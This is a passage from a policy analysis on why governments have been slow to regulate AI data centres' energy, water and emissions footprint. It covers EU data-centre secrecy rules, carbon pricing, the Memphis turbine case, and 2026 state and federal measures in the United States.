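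Sovereignty is the EU's other reason for wanting fewer obstacles. European companies and governments depend heavily on American cloud providers, and in April 2025 the Commission set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. But it has not abandoned environmental rules for data centres. Stan (2026) reported in *EU tells Big Tech* that Energy Commissioner Dan Jørgensen said technology companies must support clean power and recycle waste heat. Stan also reported that a dispute over nuclear power had delayed a sustainability label for data centres, which is an ordinary political obstacle. By October the Commission had proposed a common rating scheme and was consulting on minimum performance standards until 14 December, according to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

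The American government has been more direct. President Trump's executive order on AI of January 2025 lists its aims as "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security." The AI Action Plan that followed in July promises to "reject radical climate dogma and bureaucratic red tape" to build data centres and the power supplies they need. An order signed the same day told federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres.

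Ebert and colleagues list other retreats from regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced what it called the biggest deregulatory action in the country's history, and the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped defending its climate disclosure rules in court. In December 2025, after strong opposition in Congress to blocking state AI laws, the president issued an order to challenge those laws by other means. But the order proposes exempting state rules on data centre infrastructure from a future federal ban on state AI laws.

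The security argument is a case against limiting the total amount of computing. If AI has important military uses and China will keep building data centres, an American limit could weaken the United States and might move some computing to a dirtier grid. The argument hardly applies to disclosure, and efficient cooling may even help a country that is short of power. For example, a site with a 130-megawatt grid connection can run 100 megawatts of computers at a PUE of 1.3 and 118 megawatts at 1.1. China itself already has mandatory efficiency standards.

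Some governments have almost certainly chosen growth, since they have said so, but it is less clear how much of the lag this explains. The European and American cuts apply to companies in general, so they reflect attitudes to regulation more than attitudes to AI. They also came late. Even before them, President Biden's administration, which cared more about climate policy and issued two executive orders on AI, never set a general limit on AI's footprint.

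### The case for relying on existing law

A tonne of carbon dioxide from generating electricity does the same damage whether the electricity runs a chatbot or a refrigerator. If the price of electricity includes a charge for that tonne, regulators don't have to decide which uses need their own rules. In 2019 more than 3,500 American economists, including over two dozen Nobel laureates, signed a statement in favour of a carbon tax. They argued that a high enough tax would "replace the need for various carbon regulations that are less efficient". The statement doesn't mention AI, but its reasoning applies to any use of electricity.

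The argument is stronger where the government caps total emissions, as the EU does for power stations and heavy industry. Companies must hold an allowance for every tonne they emit, and the number of new allowances falls each year. Suppose data centres use an extra terawatt-hour and power stations emit 345,000 tonnes to supply it. The power stations then need 345,000 more allowances, which raises the price until other companies emit less. An efficiency rule that saved a terawatt-hour would free the same number of allowances for a steelworks or another power station to use, so total emissions might not fall.

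Economists call this the waterbed effect. In the EU it is only partial, because a reserve mechanism withdraws some surplus allowances and can cancel them. Anyone who proposes limiting AI's energy use in Europe to protect the climate still has to explain what the limit would achieve beyond the cap.

Other general laws also apply to data centres. Ebert and colleagues note that EU countries must require companies that use more than 10 terajoules of energy a year to have an energy audit every four years, and those that use more than 85 to have an energy management system. A company that draws 2.7 megawatts continuously reaches the higher threshold, so any operator of a large AI data centre far exceeds it. Ebert and colleagues add that authorities can use the EU's Water Framework Directive to limit how much water a data centre takes. In the United States, the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water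 Act cover pollution from data centres and from the power stations that supply them.

Some people who hold this view also think the problem is exaggerated. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, argued in *Rethinking Concerns About AI's Energy Use* (2024) that many early claims about AI's energy consumption were "inflated and misleading". Based on the IEA's growth rates, AI-focused data centres used about 170 TWh in 2025, or 0.6% of the world's electricity. A government looking for large savings might do better starting with heating, cars or steel. But Castro also recommended developing energy transparency standards for AI models, so his argument is mainly against limits.

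The British government came closest to arguing that no special rules are needed in its 2023 White Paper, which relied on existing environmental law. Large British companies must disclose their energy use and emissions, but Ebert and colleagues note that the figures don't separate AI or data centres from other activities. They also consider the general efficiency rules for buildings poorly suited to data centres, which use so much energy.

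Governments may not need special rules for AI's footprint where general law is adequate, but this explains the inaction of only a few of them. If it were the usual reason, governments with the strongest general law should have written the fewest rules for AI, and the record is closer to the opposite. The EU caps power-sector emissions and is also the only one of the ten governments to require any disclosure about models. The United States has neither a national carbon price nor a federal rule on AI's footprint.

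### Where existing law stops

The World Bank estimated in 2025 that carbon taxes and trading systems covered about 28% of the world's emissions. The gaps matter for AI because the IEA expected the United States and China to account for nearly 80% of the growth in data centres' electricity use to 2030. Some American states price emissions from power stations, but Texas, one of the main places for new data centres, doesn't. China's national trading system covers power stations, but it has so far tied their allowances to the amount of electricity they generate. The supply of allowances therefore rises with demand for electricity, and the waterbed argument, which relies on a fixed cap, fails there.

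General law can also weaken just when people are relying on it. In June 2025 the EPA proposed to repeal all its limits on greenhouse gas emissions from power stations. A government can consistently argue either that AI needs no special rules because the power sector has strict ones, or that the power sector needs looser rules so that AI can grow. If it makes both arguments, it leaves nobody responsible for limiting the emissions.

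Thresholds in general laws can also exempt data centres. The United Arab Emirates requires emissions reports from organisations that emit more than half a million tonnes a year, including emissions from the electricity they buy. If that electricity produced 400 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour, an operator would have to draw about 143 megawatts around the clock to reach the threshold. OpenAI's planned one-gigawatt site there would exceed it many times over, but an operator with five conventional data centres of 25 megawatts each would stay below it.

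Where a carbon price exists, it probably affects power stations more than AI. At €75 a tonne and emissions of 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, it adds 2.6 cents to each kilowatt-hour, or €26 million a year for a company that uses a terawatt-hour. Data centres that use that much electricity cost billions of euros to build and equip. Supporters of carbon pricing would not object, since the aim is to cut emissions wherever that is cheapest. Ebert and colleagues are less willing to rely on the market. They want users to have a right to switch off unnecessary AI features, which companies often build into products without giving people a real choice.

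A carbon price doesn't cover water. Taking water does little harm in a wet region in winter but may do serious harm in a drought, so the remedy has to be local. Permits can provide that remedy if the authorities know how much water a site will use. In Cerrillos, Chile, residents went to court to get information about a planned Google data centre, which, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, was planned to use about 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day. A further ruling suspended its construction. General law worked there, but only because residents had the time and money to go to court.

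Most governments that import AI hardware have no direct control over the emissions from making it. The EU charges for the carbon emitted in making some imported goods, such as steel, cement and aluminium, but not chips or servers. The countries that make the chips have their own carbon prices, though these can be low. Taiwan's fee, which applies to emissions from 2025 onwards, has a standard rate of about $10 a tonne. A European government that relies on its own carbon price therefore covers the emissions from its data centres' electricity, but very few of those from making the hardware inside them.

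The last gap in general rules is that they don't account for the limits of local grids. A hundred megawatts of new demand can be trivial in one place and overload the network in another, but a national carbon price is the same in both. Canada has a policy for cleaning up its electricity but no disclosure rules for data centres. When demand outgrew the grid, the provinces stepped in. Ontario amended its Electricity Act in 2025 to gain more control over which data centres it connects, and British Columbia went further by setting limits specifically for AI data centres and cryptocurrency mining.

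## Are the data missing or withheld?

A regulator may lack a figure because nobody has measured it, because a company has measured it but keeps it private, or because an authority holds it but is not allowed to publish it. Only the first case fully supports the view that regulation lags because data are missing. In the second, a government can order the company to report the figure, and in the third, the government already has it.

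| Why the figure is absent | Examples | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has measured it | The full footprint of making AI chips; the energy agents use in general | Research and agreed methods |
| A company keeps it private | The number of prompts Gemini answers; how a company's electricity use divides between AI and other services | A duty to report |
| An authority may not publish it | The energy and water use of individual European data centres; most energy documentation under the AI Act | A change in confidentiality rules |

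Some figures are hard to obtain even for data centre operators. In a colocation data centre, customers rent space and install their own servers, so the operator may know little about what the machines can do. The standard test behind the EU's measure of server capacity also doesn't capture the performance of accelerators, the chips that do most AI computing. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, pointed this out to the European Commission before the reporting rules took effect.

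Companies have many of the figures that regulators lack. Google, for example, has not published how many prompts Gemini answers, but it must know, because its researchers needed prompt counts to calculate the median energy use per prompt.

### How the EU came to keep its own data secret

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires member states to have data centre operators publish information such as energy use, water use and reuse of waste heat for sites of 500 kilowatts or more, except where the law protects trade secrets. Operators also report to a European database, which publishes totals.

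The European Commission then had to write the detailed rules. Its draft *Commission Delegated Regulation* (December 2023) provided for publishing data "in an aggregated manner", by country and for the whole EU. The draft didn't prevent officials from releasing a single site's figures on request, and EU law gives the public a right to request environmental information.

The industry group DIGITALEUROPE warned in January 2024 that the Commission might have to publish data in response to "access requests from competitors and NGOs". It proposed a new paragraph requiring the Commission and national governments to keep all the reported information confidential. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), an investigation for the journalism group Investigate Europe, found that Microsoft had proposed an identical article.

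The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2024), adopted that March, contains the lobby group's paragraph almost word for word. Both texts class the figures as "confidential information affecting the commercial interests of operators and owners of data centres" and cite the same exceptions in the same two laws on public access. The main change is that the adopted version specifies information "for individual data centres".

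The industry did not get everything it wanted. The Commission left out DIGITALEUROPE's request that the authorities erase each site's figures within two years, which would have made it hard even for the Commission to follow a site over time. *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, by the British barristers' chambers Landmark Chambers, notes that the Commission also rejected other requests from both Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE, and that it consulted many more organisations. So the evidence that companies drafted the secrecy clause is very strong, but it doesn't show that they controlled the whole regulation.

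The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. An official added anonymously that the Commission had received many comments on this and adopted a text reflecting them. The claim that confidentiality was always included is partly right, because the draft would have published only totals, but it did not make every site's figures a commercial secret. Microsoft said that it supports greater transparency and is taking steps towards it, while protecting confidential business information.

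According to the regulation's preamble, the Commission considered this confidentiality clause necessary because the directive protects trade secrets and requires the European database to publish aggregated data. This argument is weak, because protecting trade secrets doesn't make every reported figure a trade secret, and the directive requires operators to publish figures for their own sites, as the preamble acknowledges.

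The two laws are now in tension. According to the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), what the public can see about a site depends on how each country has written the directive into national law. Schmidt and Joyner report that a senior Commission official emailed national authorities in early 2025 to remind them that they were "obliged to keep confidential" the figures for individual sites. For *Data Centre Silence* (2026), the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked all 27 EU countries for the full set of indicators and the Commission for a sample. It says its reporters met a "wall of silence".

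### The Aarhus objection

Ten legal scholars told Investigate Europe that the clause could break EU transparency rules. Their main concern was the Aarhus Convention, which binds the EU and gives the public rights to environmental information. Under the convention, an authority may refuse a request for information if disclosure would harm a legitimate commercial interest, but it must interpret that exception narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure.

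Landmark Chambers thinks the clause is vulnerable because it leaves authorities no room to weigh competing interests. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities must weigh the interests in each individual case, although legislators may give them general criteria. The committee that oversees the convention reached a similar conclusion about Slovakia, whose nuclear regulator had listed whole categories of information as sensitive. It found that keeping entire categories secret unconditionally breached the convention.

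The convention is even stricter about emissions, requiring authorities to disclose information on them that is relevant to protecting the environment. It is unclear how much this would help here. Waste heat may count as an emission, but a site's electricity consumption is not clearly one, because the carbon dioxide comes from a power station elsewhere. The lack of any case-by-case judgement is therefore the stronger objection, because it applies to every figure in the database.

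In May 2026, thirty-five members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the clause. *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reported that the Commission was already signalling that it would keep most of it. A draft regulation from March, which the Irish law firm Philip Lee summarised, kept site data confidential except for what appears on a new efficiency label. The Commission published the finished regulation on 21 September, and Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme* reported that the Parliament and national governments had two months to respond.

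The label shows ratios, so it will not settle the dispute. Suppose two data centres each use half a litre of water per kilowatt-hour of computing. If the servers in one consume 10 gigawatt-hours a year and those in the other consume 1,000, the first centre uses 5 million litres of water and the second uses 500 million. A town deciding whether it can supply another data centre needs these totals. Lighthouse Reports makes this complaint about the finished scheme in *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026), arguing that the Commission has the real figures and is withholding them.

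The newsroom filed its case in late September. The committee was due to decide in November whether to consider it, according to *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026). Even if the newsroom wins, the committee can find a breach of the treaty but can't strike down an EU law.

### Does secrecy encourage operators to report?

The best practical defence of the clause is that it may produce better data. Sources close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that officials feared operators would stop reporting, despite their legal duty, if each site's information became public. A regulator might reasonably accept secrecy to get a complete database, since it can set standards using unpublished figures.

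The Commission received reports from around 770 data centres, or 36% of those that should have reported, and judged only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable. If the errors were spread evenly, it had sound figures for about 29% of eligible sites.

Schmidt and Joyner presented the 36% as the figure for April 2026, but it seems to come from the first round of reporting, in 2024. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* attributes the same figures to a Commission technical report from June 2025. Compliance may have improved since then. In the Netherlands, however, *Most major Dutch data centres keep energy usage secret* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the government agency collecting the data lists 104 data centres, while the industry association counted 186 commercial ones at the end of 2025.

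The totals also suggest large gaps. Stanciuc gives the Commission's figure for 2025 as 20.7 TWh, based on incomplete data, while the Commission's regulation puts the EU's data centre consumption at 76.8 TWh in 2018. The older estimate may include many sites too small to report, but these are unlikely to account for nearly three-quarters of the total. Stanciuc also reports rises of 26% in electricity use and 52% in water use. Without knowing how many more sites reported, nobody can tell how much of these rises is real growth.

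Operators had the promise of secrecy before the first reporting deadline in September 2024, but most still didn't report. Even fewer might have reported without that promise. The first round also came only six months after the rules, and the regulation let operators omit some figures they couldn't yet measure. Still, the result gives the Commission little reason to think that secrecy is enough to get operators to report.

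The Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, found that many operators had withheld some or all of the required data because they considered it confidential. This finding could support either side. Operators may not have trusted the authorities to keep the data secret, particularly when the directive and the regulation conflict, and clearer protection might then help. Or they may have used confidentiality as an excuse, in which case the remedy is to enforce the reporting duty.

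If some countries published site figures and others did not, researchers could help settle the question by checking whether operators reported less often in the countries that did. The Commission's reminder to national authorities made that comparison less likely. But there is a precedent in other industries, where the EU has for years published the emissions of individual power stations, steelworks and chemical plants in a public register, and their operators still have to report.

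The low reporting rate has also become an argument against binding limits. In a position paper dated December 2025, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) opposed minimum performance standards for data centres as premature, arguing that the EU lacked robust baseline data from several rounds of reporting. Critics can easily call this hypocritical, because the group had earlier campaigned for secrecy.

The two positions are more compatible than they look. The secrecy clause hides figures from the public but not from the Commission, which can see every site's report. The Commission lacks a baseline because operators failed to report or reported badly, though the group's members may have reported in full. The more serious problem is that companies can delay a standard by withholding the data it depends on. A government can prevent that by fining operators that don't report, or by assuming poor performance when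 they supply no figure.

### What lawmakers can't see

The AI Act has a similar arrangement for models. Ebert and colleagues point out that authorities must keep the energy documentation they receive under the Act confidential, so researchers, campaigners and the public can't see it. The AI Office could in principle compare the training energy of every major model on the European market, while outsiders would still have to estimate it.

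Secrecy of this kind leaves legislators short of data. The officials who receive the figures can't pass a law by themselves, and legislators don't routinely see those figures. They may have to rely instead on documents like Obono's communication to the French National Assembly, which contains a tenfold error for Gemini. A parliament might sincerely say that it lacks the data to set a limit even though an EU office has them.

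The files still lack some of what a legislator would need. The act's energy documentation has gaps, and the EU database would not fill them even if every operator reported, because it covers whole buildings. A complete, public version would be very useful to a water company or a town council, but it could not provide the baseline for a limit on a chatbot.

### Amazon's water and American bitcoin

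In the United States, companies have more freedom to decide what to reveal. In October 2025 The Guardian reported on a leaked Amazon document about a campaign to promote the company's water-saving efforts. According to the newspaper, Amazon's cloud division had chosen to count only the water its data centres used directly, not the water used to generate their electricity, because a fuller figure might damage its reputation. Amazon called the document obsolete and said it misrepresented the company's current strategy.

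The document is evidence that at least one large company had a broader figure and preferred a narrower one. It doesn't show that Amazon broke the law, because no federal law required it to publish either figure. The narrow boundary is also common. Google's water figure for Gemini leaves out power stations too, and a company can reasonably argue that the power station's owner should account for that water. But Google discloses what its figure leaves out, and without that disclosure readers couldn't correct for the omission.

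The federal government can collect such data itself. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, can require companies to answer its surveys. In early 2024 it used an emergency procedure to order cryptocurrency miners, whose warehouses of specialised computers resemble data centres, to report their electricity use. A mining company and a Texas industry association sued, arguing that there was no emergency and that the agency had skipped the usual public consultation. The EIA dropped the emergency survey within weeks and agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

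The missing figures in that case were easy to measure, since miners pay electricity bills. A lawsuit over procedure stopped the survey, though the EIA remained free to try again through the slower route. The case fits neither explanation perfectly. The government wanted the data but lost them because an organised industry objected and the agency had taken a legal short cut.

The usual estimate that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 comes from a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory model. Like the IEA's global estimate, it relies largely on data about server shipments. This method works fairly well for a national total, but it can't show how much electricity a particular company or site uses.

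### How much a consumption figure gives away

Companies have commercial and security reasons for wanting secrecy, some better than others. DIGITALEUROPE argued that a competitor who knew the number of server racks in a building could work out its hardware and the services it sold, especially alongside other indicators. Microsoft argued in a submission, quoted by Landmark Chambers, that figures for electricity and data traffic would show competitors where to invest. It also warned that attackers could use a site's bandwidth to calculate how much traffic they would need to overwhelm it.

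Ebert and colleagues reply that energy figures for AI models are very unlikely to reveal how a company has designed its systems. Consumption depends on the model's architecture, the number of requests it handles at once, the scheduling software, the reuse of stored answers, the cooling and many other factors, so many different combinations produce the same figure.

A simple example supports them. The 7-kilowatt server in the earlier example used 0.29 Wh for an answer. A server that draws half the power and works at half the speed would also use 0.29 Wh per answer, so someone who sees only that figure can't tell which server produced the answer. A competitor might narrow the options by timing the answers, but anyone with an account can already do that.

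Google and OpenAI's chief executive have both volunteered figures for the environmental footprint of a single request, which weakens the claim that such figures are valuable secrets.

Ebert and colleagues go too far when they conclude that trade secret protection doesn't apply to any of the disclosures they propose. Their argument is about reverse-engineering hardware and software, but they also want companies to publish the number of requests each service handles. A competitor could learn a great deal about a service's market share from that number, though nothing about its design. Even if a company withheld the number, a competitor could calculate it by dividing the service's annual energy use by its average energy per request. A total of 1 TWh and an average of 0.4 Wh, for instance, would mean 2.5 trillion requests a year. Ebert and colleagues accept that companies may consider the more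 detailed figures commercially sensitive.

Their reply doesn't fully answer Microsoft's point about individual buildings either. Suppose planning documents show that a data centre can draw 50 megawatts. At full power all year, it would use 438 gigawatt-hours. If its operator reports 219, competitors and customers learn that it is about half full, and a customer could use that to negotiate a lower price. This is a commercial cost, though a modest one if the figure is a year old when published. The public interest in knowing how much a site takes from a strained grid or a shrinking reservoir will often outweigh it.

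The security argument justifies much less secrecy than the EU adopted. Knowing a data centre's bandwidth might help an attacker, but it's hard to see how knowing last year's water consumption would. The directive already exempts data centres used for defence and civil protection. Landmark Chambers notes that the Commission did not rely on the Aarhus Convention's security exception and justified the secrecy clause only on commercial grounds.

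The Commission could have adopted a narrower confidentiality rule in 2024. DIGITALEUROPE's submission cites a draft study for the Commission that recommended keeping data storage, processing and traffic figures confidential. As a fallback, the group asked for guidance, in line with the study, on which figures to protect. Such a rule would have met the main security concern and still let the public see each site's annual electricity and water use.

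## Do rules come once the harm is near and visible?

If governments hold back because AI's harms are distant and uncertain, we would expect them to regulate the local and immediate ones first. The United States in 2026 is a good test because the federal government was cutting environmental rules. New rules that appeared anyway should show which harms led politicians to act.

### What the neighbours notice

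Electricity bills are the most widely shared complaint, and the evidence on them is mixed. PJM, which runs the grid for about 65 million people in thirteen states and Washington, DC, holds auctions to secure enough power stations for future years. Its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion, or 63% of the cost of the auction for 2025/26, to existing and forecast data centres. That is about $140 for each resident, though businesses pay part of it. But Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states where demand had grown tended to have smaller price rises, because more customers shared the fixed costs of the grid.

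Both findings can be right. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year and delivers 10 TWh, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then adds 2 TWh of demand. If the grid has spare capacity, the price falls to 8.3 cents. If the grid needs upgrades costing $400 million a year and all customers share the cost, the price rises to 11.7 cents. If the utility builds the upgrades but the data centre never opens, the other customers pay 14 cents.

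Water use varies even more between sites. The 2025 press release *Governor Vetoes Papan Bill to Track Data Center Water Use*, from the Office of Assemblymember Diane Papan, puts it at 300,000 to 5 million gallons a day, or about 1.1 million to 19 million litres. At one litre per kilowatt-hour, the water ratio Google has disclosed, a site would need about 790 megawatts of computing to use 19 million litres a day, so a site that uses this much is either very large or wastes water on cooling. Whether anyone notices depends on how much water the area has.

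The evidence is thinnest for noise. Residents near some data centres complain of a constant hum, but whether it affects their health is uncertain. *How Colorado Can Mandate Data Center Transparency* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) recommends an independent investigation of infrasound (sound too low-pitched for most people to hear) at sites near homes and schools. It also recommends air and temperature monitors at the edges of sites.

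### Gas turbines in Memphis

The best-known case of data-centre air pollution is in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI opened Colossus in 2024. The grid could not supply enough power at first, so the company brought in gas turbines. These emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit legal group, published aerial images showing 35 turbines on the site, when xAI had no air permit for any of them. The group estimated that the turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

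Measurements of air pollution near the site have produced conflicting results. University of Tennessee researchers found from satellite data that peak nitrogen dioxide levels nearby had risen by 79%, according to Time magazine. Tests the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of pollution, but they were brief and did not measure ozone, the main component of smog.

Federal law already required permits for large sources of air pollution. But the county health department at first treated the turbines as temporary equipment that could run for up to 364 days without a permit. It granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the first ones arrived. In January 2026 The Guardian reported an EPA ruling that such turbines need permits even when temporary.

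Memphis therefore shows that governments don't always act promptly, even when a harm is close to home. The source of pollution was visible and there was a law against it, but residents still waited a year while the authorities argued over an exemption. City leaders also wanted xAI's investment.

The same turbines also emit carbon dioxide, but the public argument was mostly about smog. The 15 turbines with permits can generate 247 megawatts. If they ran at full power all year and emitted half a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, they would release about 1.1 million tonnes, more than fifty times the 20,000 tonnes reported in Mistral's study of its model.

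### New Jersey and California

New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, signed a reporting law on 27 August 2026. As Nieto-Munoz (2026) reports in *New NJ law requires data centers to report water and energy use*, data center operators must report to the state's utility regulator every six months on their total energy use, the energy used by cooling and by computing equipment, peak daily water use, water sources and backup power supplies. The regulator will publish a summary, but the law limits what the public can obtain through records requests. Campaigners also objected that nobody will audit the figures and that the law doesn't cap anything.

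The chosen figures are more useful to a utility than to a climate scientist. Peak daily water use shows whether pipes and reservoirs can meet demand on a hot day, but not how much water a site uses in a year. The energy figures are enough to calculate a site's PUE. Sherrill had campaigned on freezing electricity rates, after household bills in the state rose by 17% to 20% in June 2025. On the same day, she also ended a $500 million tax credit programme meant to attract data centres.

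California went further on 21 September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven laws. The package requires data centres to disclose more about the resources they use and to pay for the grid and water upgrades they need, according to a governor's office release summarised in Xinhua's *California enacts 7 laws tightening data center rules* (2026).

Three of the laws concern electricity costs. SB 886 and AB 2383 require data centres to pay for the transmission upgrades that connect them and the generation that serves them (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *Nation-Leading Data Center Regulations Head to Governor’s Desk*). In the earlier example, the data centre would pay the extra $400 million and everyone else would still pay 10 cents. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) adds that a developer whose project closes early or uses less power than planned can face charges, which protects other customers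 from having to pay 14 cents. Developers must also disclose whether they have applied for a connection elsewhere for the same project, which should give regulators better forecasts of demand. The third law, SB 1168, directs the state utility regulator to examine data centres' energy use and protect other customers from rate rises (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *California lawmakers pass slew of data center bills*).

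Maxwell (2026), in *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash*, describes the other four laws. AB 2469 stops local governments from approving a new or larger data centre until the developer discloses its projected water use, and AB 2619 requires operators to report their water sources and consumption. SB 887 ends data centres' blanket exemptions from environmental review. AB 1577 requires sites of 10 megawatts or more to report their energy use, PUE, cooling methods and on-site generation to the state's Energy Commission, according to BillTrack50's *CA AB1577* (2026). It also requires developers to give local authorities a noise estimate when they apply for a permit. The commission will publish only anonymised totals, much as the EU does.

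Associations representing cities and counties opposed the water law, arguing in a July letter quoted by LAist that it "undermines local governments' ability to protect and represent their communities". But the water district in Santa Clara, which has many data centres, supported both water bills.

Newsom had vetoed a similar water-reporting bill in October 2025, saying he was "reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements" without understanding how they would affect businesses and consumers, as GovTech's *Newsom Faces New Data Center Test as Backlash Builds* reports. According to CalMatters, that year's attempt to protect other customers from data centres' electricity costs only required regulators to write a report by 2027. Eleven months after the veto, he signed much stronger laws without waiting for that report. Missing information is unlikely to have been the main obstacle in 2025,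 since he acted without it in 2026. Public opinion had changed much more than the available information. Newsom called data centres "a bipartisan issue" and criticised President Trump for ignoring public opinion, according to KTVU's *California lawmakers pass slew of data center bills*.

Other states acted too. Pillsbury reports that New York's governor paused some environmental permits for the largest new data centres in July 2026, and Texas ordered an audit of the projects waiting to connect to its grid.

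### Forty-one local votes

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that the side favouring limits won 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. CNBC also counted 41 measures, in ten states.

| Result | Measures | What they did |
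|---|---|---|
| Approved limits | 20 | Banned some or all data centres (17) or paused development for six months (3) |
| Approved limits | 5 | Introduced zoning, votes on large projects or financial guarantees |
| Approved limits | 2 | Expressed opposition, without binding force |
| Rejected support | 6 | Would have rezoned land, allowed a new use or upheld terms for a project |
| Rejected support | 7 | Would have expressed support, without binding force |
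| Rejected limits | 1 | Would have required a review of certain developments |

The industry lost almost everywhere it faced a vote. However, twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio, and a measure usually reaches the ballot because a project is already controversial there, so these results may not reflect American opinion as a whole.

Under a measure in Grove City, Ohio, developers now need voters' approval for any project that uses more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. These thresholds reflect what worried people, and none of them covers carbon.

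Many of these votes were about data centres that nobody had built yet, so voters were acting on expected harm. Colorado also had no data centre of 100 megawatts or more in operation when the Federation of American Scientists called for monitoring there, though developers had proposed or begun five. So people can act before harm happens, even when it is somewhat uncertain. Knowing where the harm would occur and who would suffer it seems to matter more. That is harder to know for climate damage, because nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular data centre.

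### Three bills on reporting and one on bills

Proposals in Congress have become tougher since 2024, but none has become law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes the first two bills below and a separate one on electricity costs. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026) describes the third bill below.

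| Bill | Sites covered | Duty | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markey's bill, 2024 | No threshold | Voluntary reporting, plus a federal study | None | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| AI Environmental Impacts Act, June 2026 (Beyer and Barragán; Markey in the Senate) | AI data centres above 50 megawatts | Annual public reports to the EPA on the "full range of environmental impacts" | Yes, but no amount in the bill | House version in committee |
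| Data Center Oversight Act, October 2026 (Vindman) | Large data centres, existing and proposed | Disclosure of energy, water, ownership and costs that could reach other customers, for publication by the EIA | Up to $1 million a day | Introduced |

The Beyer and Barragán bill counts connected facilities together, so a company couldn't escape it by splitting a campus into small buildings. But its 50-megawatt threshold is a hundred times the EU's 500 kilowatts. An operator that fails to report would first have a chance to correct this, and the EPA could fine it only if the report was more than six months late. The bill gives the EPA no extra money for this work.

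Vindman's maximum fine would be much harder to ignore. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a data centre drawing 100 megawatts spends about $190,000 a day on electricity, and the fine could be five times that amount. Vindman's bill would also require operators to disclose whether they are within 1,000 feet of a home, school, hospital or national park, and whether they have signed nondisclosure agreements with public officials.

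The proposal that got furthest was about household electricity bills. The Ratepayer Protection Act would direct state regulators to consider making data centres above 100 megawatts pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. The House passed it by 417 votes to 3 in September, while the reporting bill stayed in committee. Senate Democrats then blocked it, although senators voted 57 to 43 in favour. The House vote is less impressive because the act only asks states to consider the change, but no environmental bill on data centres has had nearly as much support.

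All these bills will lapse unless they pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control the House, which improves the chances of a new version of the reporting bill.

### Carbon is mostly an afterthought

The table shows which harms the main measures address. "Indirect" means a measure could affect the harm or help someone estimate it but doesn't name it.

| Measure | Electricity bills | Water | Noise | Local air pollution | Greenhouse gases |
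|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey's reporting law | Indirect | Reporting | No | Indirect | Indirect |
| California: SB 886, AB 2383, SB 1168 | Cost rules | No | No | Indirect | Indirect |
| California: AB 2469, AB 2619 | No | Reporting and cost rules | No | No | No |
| California: AB 1577 | Indirect | Indirect | Reporting | Indirect | Indirect |
| California: SB 887 | Indirect | Review | Review | Review | Review |
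| Local bans | Little effect | Prevented locally | Prevented locally | Prevented locally | Little effect |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Cost rules | No | No | No | No |
| Beyer and Barragán's bill | No | Reporting | Unclear | Reporting | Reporting |
| Vindman's bill | Reporting | Reporting | Indirect | No | Indirect |

New Jersey's law doesn't require operators to report emissions, and according to BillTrack50's summary, neither does AB 1577. Yet an official with the energy report could easily calculate the emissions from a site's grid electricity. If a site uses 500 gigawatt-hours a year from a grid that emits 250 grams per kilowatt-hour, its electricity causes 125,000 tonnes of emissions a year. On-site turbines would also require fuel records. Missing data therefore can't explain why these laws require operators to report water use but not carbon, and the distance of the harm is a better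 explanation.

State legislators in California and New Jersey have another defence, because both states already charge power stations for carbon emissions. California has its own carbon market, and New Jersey belongs to one with other north-eastern states. Legislators could reasonably say they left carbon to those systems. Congress can't make that argument, because there is no national carbon price.

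California's package addresses emissions indirectly. It requires developers to bring new clean energy on to the grid. Under AB 2383, a data centre with its own zero-emission power can also reduce what it pays towards new generation, according to Pillsbury, so developers can get a discount for using solar panels and batteries but not gas turbines. SB 887 probably matters too, because environmental reviews in California must consider greenhouse gases. But Newsom presented the package mainly as protection for Californians' bills and communities.

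Local bans may do nothing for the climate. If a town refuses a data centre and the developer builds it in another state, the town avoids the noise and water demand, but the data centre still causes emissions, and it causes more if the new site's grid is dirtier.

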